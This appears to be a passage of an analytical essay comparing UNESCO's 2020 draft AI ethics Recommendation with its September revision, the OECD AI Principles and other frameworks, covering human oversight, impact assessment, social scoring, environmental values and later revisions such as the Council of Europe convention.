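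Liability also depends on evidence. Both drafts call for systems that auditors can examine and decisions they can trace. In September, the experts added that liability laws need transparency to work, and that people have a right to know when a decision rests on an algorithm and to ask for an explanation. Negotiators removed the word "right" because some governments wanted to keep to the rights in the Universal Declaration. But they also added that people should be able to put their case to a staff member who can "review and correct the decision", which would probably help the family in the example more than any general statement about responsibility.

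The experts weakened a related clause on harms to users. Under the May version, states were to ensure that these harms could be "investigated, punished, and redressed". The September version calls for strong enforcement but leaves out punishment.

### How much control people may give up

The May version allows people to "share control" with AI systems for the sake of efficacy. In September the experts changed this wording to "rely on". In both versions, humans decide whether to cede control and can do so only "in limited contexts", which the experts did not define. They also wrote that oversight includes public oversight, so it is not only the operator's job.

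The September rule on life-and-death decisions was the first fixed limit. In April 2021, GPD called it "very narrow" and said it would miss decisions such as criminal sentencing. GPD wanted a final human decision to be required or available whenever AI seriously affects someone's rights. The experts had already gone further in health care, where they wanted humans to make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment in general.

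A refused welfare claim is not normally a life-and-death decision, so this rule would let the office automate refusals. The 2021 wording might not allow this, because a family could lose its home after a refusal, and that is hard to reverse. Negotiators also added that, "as a rule", people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. GPD still thought that August that the language on oversight was too weak.

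The quality of a human decision also depends on the conditions in which someone makes it. A case worker with two minutes for each claim will mostly approve the model's suggestions. Neither draft specifies how much time, information or authority a reviewer should have.

### Safety and catastrophic harm

The May version distinguishes safety risks, which are unintended harms, from security risks, which are vulnerabilities to attack. It gives governments the leading role in addressing both. It also calls for continuous support for research into the risks of "different approaches to realize long-term AI", to avoid "catastrophic harms". It does not define "long-term AI", which presumably means much more capable future systems.

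In September the experts kept the call for research but dropped both phrases. Under the revised text, states should support research on "potential safety and security risks of AI technologies". This wording is broad enough to include catastrophic risks, but a government could also comply by funding only research on present-day systems. The experts gave no reason for the change.

The experts also called for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety", where the May version had proposed such levels only for transparency. They added a statement, taken almost word for word from the UN committee, that privacy-protecting access to good data will make AI safe and secure. This is a partial answer at best, because good training data does not prevent misuse or stop a capable system from behaving in ways its developers did not intend.

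### Ethical impact assessment

UNESCO proposed in the working document that an assessment should begin by asking whether AI is appropriate in a given part of the public sector and, if so, which method to use. The assessment would cover everyone a system might affect as well as the data used to train it. UNESCO acknowledged that different methods of ethical reasoning can lead to different conclusions. The result may therefore depend on who does the assessment, which is a good reason for outside review.

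In May the experts "encouraged" states to introduce impact assessments. Public authorities would have to answer UNESCO's two questions about their own systems, with external review. The UN committee welcomed this but wanted assessments to be more prominent and linked to existing methods for assessing human rights impacts. It also asked for more on due diligence, an organisation's duty to look for the harm it might cause and deal with it.

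The experts followed most of this advice. They moved ethical impact assessment to the front of the policy chapter in September, wrote that states "should" introduce it, and applied due diligence to both states and companies. Public authorities had to make their assessments open to the public and check whether a system would breach human rights law. States should also be able to assess whether AI was widening the gap between rich and poor. The welfare office would have to publish its reasons for preferring the model, and this might be enough to make it choose the rules instead.

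But neither draft states what happens if the result is bad, so an organisation could find that its system was likely to harm people and launch it anyway, as long as it broke no law. The veto UNESCO had suggested for ethics officers would have filled this gap. In September the experts made the officer "independent" and extended the idea from companies to public bodies and civil society groups, but states still only had to encourage organisations to "consider" appointing one.

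Under the September draft, UNESCO would also develop the readiness assessment, help to create a "globally accepted" method for ethical impact assessment, and support research that included a published index comparing countries. Russia argued in 2021 that both assessments should be available only on request and that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Many states disagreed and pointed out that the text already limited this help to "interested Member States". The "globally accepted" method became a UNESCO method, and ethical impact assessment became one example of the assessments states might introduce. GPD saw some promise in a standard method but feared it could distract from assessments based purely on human rights. UNESCO published both assessment tools in 2023.

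### Social scoring and mass surveillance

The sentence "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" is the best known in the adopted principle of proportionality, but it is in neither of the 2020 texts. Social scoring usually means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result.

Negotiators most likely added the sentence between late April and 25 June 2021. GPD's April review criticised the life-and-death rule in the same paragraph but did not mention social scoring. In August GPD welcomed the sentence as an addition. Negotiators covered only a small part of the text at their April session, and went through this paragraph and the next 108 in more than 40 hours of online consultations. UNESCO's report on the talks does not name the country that proposed the sentence.

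Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official responsible for the Recommendation, said in the South China Morning Post article *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* that such technologies "are invasive" and infringe on human rights. She did not name any country. The 2020 test might have led to the same conclusion, since it is hard to show that watching a whole population is necessary. But a government could have argued under that test that its own programme was proportionate, and the new sentence rules out that argument.

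UN News called the sentence an explicit ban, which is too strong for a "should" in a voluntary text. Inter Press Service pointed out that UNESCO's members include countries known to carry out such surveillance. The paragraph does not define either term, so a government could claim that its surveillance is targeted or its scores serve a narrow purpose. The welfare office's model would probably not count as social scoring if it used only information relevant to a claim. If the office added shopping habits or social media posts, it would be much harder to tell whether the model counted.

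## Comparison with the OECD AI Principles and other frameworks

The experts could consult other organisations' principles as they wrote, because UNESCO had appended two tables of them to the April working document. The first table began with COMEST's twelve principles from 2019 and listed similar passages under each from other sources, including the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), the G20, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), the IEEE (an engineers' association), the Montréal Declaration and UNI Global Union (a federation of trade unions). UNESCO then listed twelve principles that were not among COMEST's, including privacy, and safety and security, both of which became principles in the May version.

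The second table covered policy measures and included all five of the OECD's policy recommendations to governments, which UNESCO had copied in. Ethical impact assessment was the only measure with no source beside it. However, Canada's 2019 directive on automated decision-making, which UNESCO listed as a source, already required federal departments to assess the impact of their systems.

### What the two surveys found

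UNESCO's tables also drew on two surveys of AI ethics documents. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents and found eleven principles. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 prominent documents and sorted their principles into eight themes.

| Subject | Jobin and colleagues | Berkman Klein Center |
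|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 of 84 (87%) | 94% |
| Fairness | 68 (81%) | 100% |
| Avoiding harm; safety and security | 60 (71%) | 81% |
| Responsibility and accountability | 60 (71%) | 97% for accountability, 78% for professional responsibility |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 97% |
| Doing good; human values | 41 (49%) | 69% |
| Autonomy; human control | 34 (40%) | 69% |
| Trust | 28 (33%) | No separate theme |
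| Sustainability | 14 (17%) | No separate theme |
| Dignity | 13 (15%) | No separate theme |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | No separate theme |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. The Center studied fewer documents and used broader themes, which probably explains most of the difference on privacy.

Both surveys show wide agreement on a few terms, but Jobin and colleagues found that documents naming the same principle often differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Some held developers accountable, others designers or "industry", and few defined responsibility. The documents also differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is, a possibility the UNESCO experts firmly ruled out.

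The agreement was also less global than it looked. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents. No African or South American country had issued one of its own, and the list included none from China. UNESCO argued, with good reason, that this imbalance justified its involvement.

### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the OECD AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work in four meetings. The OECD adopted the text on 22 May 2019, a year before the May version of the UNESCO draft.

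| | OECD AI Principles (2019) | May version (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing body | OECD, with 36 members in early 2020 | UNESCO, with 193 members |
| Addressees | Governments that adopt the text, and all AI actors | Mainly states, with guidance for AI actors and others |
| Legal standing | Not binding, but the OECD expects governments to do their utmost | Not binding once adopted, but states report on their measures |
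| Principles | 5, on growth that benefits people and the planet; human rights, democratic values and fairness; transparency; safe and secure systems; accountability | 6 values and 12 principles |
| AI actors | Those with an active role in the life cycle, including those who deploy or operate AI | Those with an active role, including those who research, design, develop, deploy or use AI |
| Environment | One of several benefits to pursue | A value, with a policy paragraph on AI's own impact |
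| Proportionality | No principle; risk management and safeguards suited to the context | A principle, with a three-part test |
| Culture | "Diversity" in a list of values | Measures on heritage, languages, artists and cultural markets |
| Gender | Reducing gender inequality, in a list of benefits | Measures on women's education, research and employment |
| Policy detail | 5 recommendations in 12 clauses | 11 actions in a chapter of 59 paragraphs |
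| Follow-up | An OECD committee writes guidance and reports within five years | States evaluate their own policies, with several optional tools |

The two organisations had different purposes. The OECD wanted to encourage innovation as well as trust, and hoped to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". UNESCO's experts agreed that ethical concerns should not hamper innovation, but warned that economic competition could lead states to write AI rules around national and commercial interests. The OECD's principles cover how to develop and use AI well, but not whether a given aim justifies using it in the first place. The May version at least raises that question by limiting AI to what is necessary.

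The OECD's shorter text was better in some respects. The OECD wanted anyone harmed by an AI system's decision to receive plain information that would help them challenge it. The transparency principle in UNESCO's May version offers individuals nothing as useful, and the experts added a right to ask for an explanation only in September. The OECD also said AI actors should respect democratic values and internationally recognised labour rights, neither of which is among the May version's values and principles. The trade unionists in the OECD's group may have helped get labour rights included.

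### Borrowed wording

The experts took several passages from the OECD almost word for word. In paragraph 87 of the May version, they asked states to "foster the development of, and access to, a digital ecosystem for ethical AI". The OECD's sentence differs only in using "governments" instead of states and "trustworthy" instead of "ethical". Both texts then recommend data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of others. The experts added that states should consider reviewing their laws on access to information.

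The definition of AI actors also starts with the OECD's words, but the experts changed the examples that follow and added people who "use" AI. The OECD has a second, wider category of "stakeholders", which covers everyone involved in AI or affected by it. Someone whose welfare claim a computer rejects is a stakeholder in the OECD's sense but would not normally be an AI actor. The experts broadened "AI actors" without defining "stakeholders", which is partly why their clauses on responsibility include so many people.

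The draft also reused the OECD's wording for a different purpose. The OECD asked governments to "review and adapt, as appropriate" their regulatory frameworks to encourage innovation and competition. The draft used the same words to open its paragraph on accountability and liability.

The draft also drew on sources other than the OECD. The May clause against restricting "lifestyle choices or personal experiences" came from the Montréal Declaration through the working document. The clause on impact assessments by public authorities closely follows *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a recommendation by the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights. However, the Commissioner asked specifically for human rights impact assessments.

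The oddest case is the paragraph on promoting dignity, where the experts turned a summary by Jobin and colleagues into a norm. The summary listed what various documents had proposed: respect from developers "in the first place", then new legislation, governance initiatives and government guidelines. The experts kept these items in the same order and added good examples of collaborative AI development.

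Reusing agreed language makes sense in a text that governments will negotiate, and UNESCO had asked for terms that matched other international texts. This approach worked less well for dignity, because a government cannot tell from a list of other people's suggestions which to adopt.

### Was the environmental value new?

UNESCO justified making the environment a foundational value partly by arguing that other frameworks neglected it. The survey by Jobin and colleagues, which found sustainability in only 14 of 84 documents, supports this. But the survey does not cover the OECD AI Principles, which include "protecting natural environments" among the benefits to pursue.

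UNESCO's table also made sustainability look like a rarer subject than it was, because it listed only COMEST, the Montréal Declaration and the survey under that heading. UNESCO put the OECD's passage on the subject under inclusiveness, and COMEST's earlier remarks on robots' electronic waste and energy consumption under autonomy.

Two earlier frameworks had gone further than the OECD. The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has ten principles, the last of which, on sustainable development, requires AI to ensure "a strong environmental sustainability of the planet". A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the principles are not in order of priority. Another principle concerns the well-being of all sentient beings, which is wider than anything in the May version.

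The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines derive seven requirements from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability). Prevention of harm, the nearest equivalent to "do no harm" in UNESCO's September 2020 draft, extends to the natural environment and all living beings. Under the requirement of "societal and environmental well-being", developers should examine how much energy a system uses in training and choose less harmful options, much as the UNESCO draft proposed. The guidelines also call for proportionality between means and ends, but only in a sentence under fairness.

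Other frameworks already included the environment as a principle, but the UNESCO draft made it a foundation for the other principles in a text meant for almost every government. Because the draft's proportionality test protects its values, including the environment, an official could reject an AI method for the environmental damage it did. The OECD's wording gives much less support for that decision because it describes environmental protection as something AI might help with.

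### Is the breadth a strength?

One argument for a broad text is that UNESCO's mandate includes culture and education. A ministry of culture or education would find little about its own work in the OECD AI Principles, which have no measures on endangered languages, training for artists or the concentration of cultural markets. The May version has measures on all three. Detail also helps governments that have no AI policy yet, since a general principle such as fairness gives them little guidance on what to do. A short text may also only move the detail elsewhere. The OECD, for example, told its committee to develop practical guidance and report on its progress by the end of 2019, and later set up an online observatory to collect countries' policies.

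UNESCO had wanted a short text that was easy to translate and explain. A small ministry could not carry out eleven policy actions at once, and the May version has no guidance on which to choose. The strength of the wording is a poor guide, since states "should" make university curricula more flexible but are only "encouraged" to introduce impact assessments for AI systems in general. More values and principles also mean more conflicts between them. The brevity of the OECD text was a political advantage too, and G20 leaders welcomed principles based on it within six weeks of its adoption.

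The draft's length did not solve the problem of enforcement either. UNESCO had given the experts a list of questions adapted from *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) by Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford philosopher. Two of them were how anyone would know whether states were following the recommendations, and what would happen if they were not. For the first, the experts suggested an observatory, a way for states to comment on each other's initiatives, and a "compliance meter" for developers to measure how well they followed the text. Neither they nor the OECD had an answer to the second.

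The draft's breadth seems defensible given UNESCO's mandate, but its lack of priorities does not. The experts could have picked a few measures for every state to start with, such as impact assessment and redress for people harmed by AI, and offered the rest as options. Even with the readiness assessment they added in September, the draft leaves most of these choices to each government.

### Which AI powers belonged to each body

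By early 2020, all 36 OECD members and eight other countries, including Brazil and Argentina, had adopted the OECD AI Principles. White & Case's *AI Watch* put the total at 46 governments by July 2021. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and Germany were among the original adopters. China, India and Russia had not adopted the principles.

UNESCO's members included China, India and Russia, but not the United States or Israel, which had both left at the end of 2018. Neither UNESCO nor the OECD therefore had both of the leading AI powers, the United States and China, as members while the experts were writing. The G20 included both and based its AI principles on the OECD's, so China, India and Russia had already accepted much of the OECD's language before UNESCO's experts first met.

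UNESCO's wider membership was therefore an advantage mainly with countries other than the major powers. More than 140 of its members had neither adopted the OECD AI Principles nor held their own G20 seat, and most of these were the low- and middle-income countries missing from the survey of ethics documents.

The OECD now has 38 members, which still include the United States but not China, India or Russia. The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, after UNESCO had adopted the Recommendation, and announced two years later that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. As of early December 2026, the United States and China are both members of UNESCO, but the United States will probably remain one for only a few more weeks.

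### What has changed since 2020

The OECD has revised its text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to cover generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. In May 2024 it made broader changes:

- AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression.
- People should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm.
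- Risk management should cover human rights, labour rights and intellectual property, and involve suppliers and users.
- Governments should make their rules on AI work together across borders.

The OECD also added "environmental sustainability" to its first principle, explaining that the subject had become considerably more important since 2019. This brings it closer to UNESCO, but the change is small. The only environmental addition to the OECD's policy recommendations was the word "sustainable" in the clause on digital ecosystems. The OECD still does not ask governments to measure AI's energy use or prefer methods that use less energy, while UNESCO's September 2020 draft included both requests. The OECD did not cite UNESCO as a reason for the change, and concern about AI's energy use had grown everywhere by then.

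The Council of Europe chose a treaty rather than a recommendation. When UNESCO's experts noted the work of the Council's AI committee in the preamble to their May 2020 draft, the committee was still studying whether a treaty was feasible. The Council adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign.

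A country that signs the convention must also ratify it to become a party, and the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks by other means. The convention is narrower in scope than UNESCO's text, with no policy programme for culture, education or the environment. But it is legally binding on governments that ratify it, unlike the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD AI Principles.
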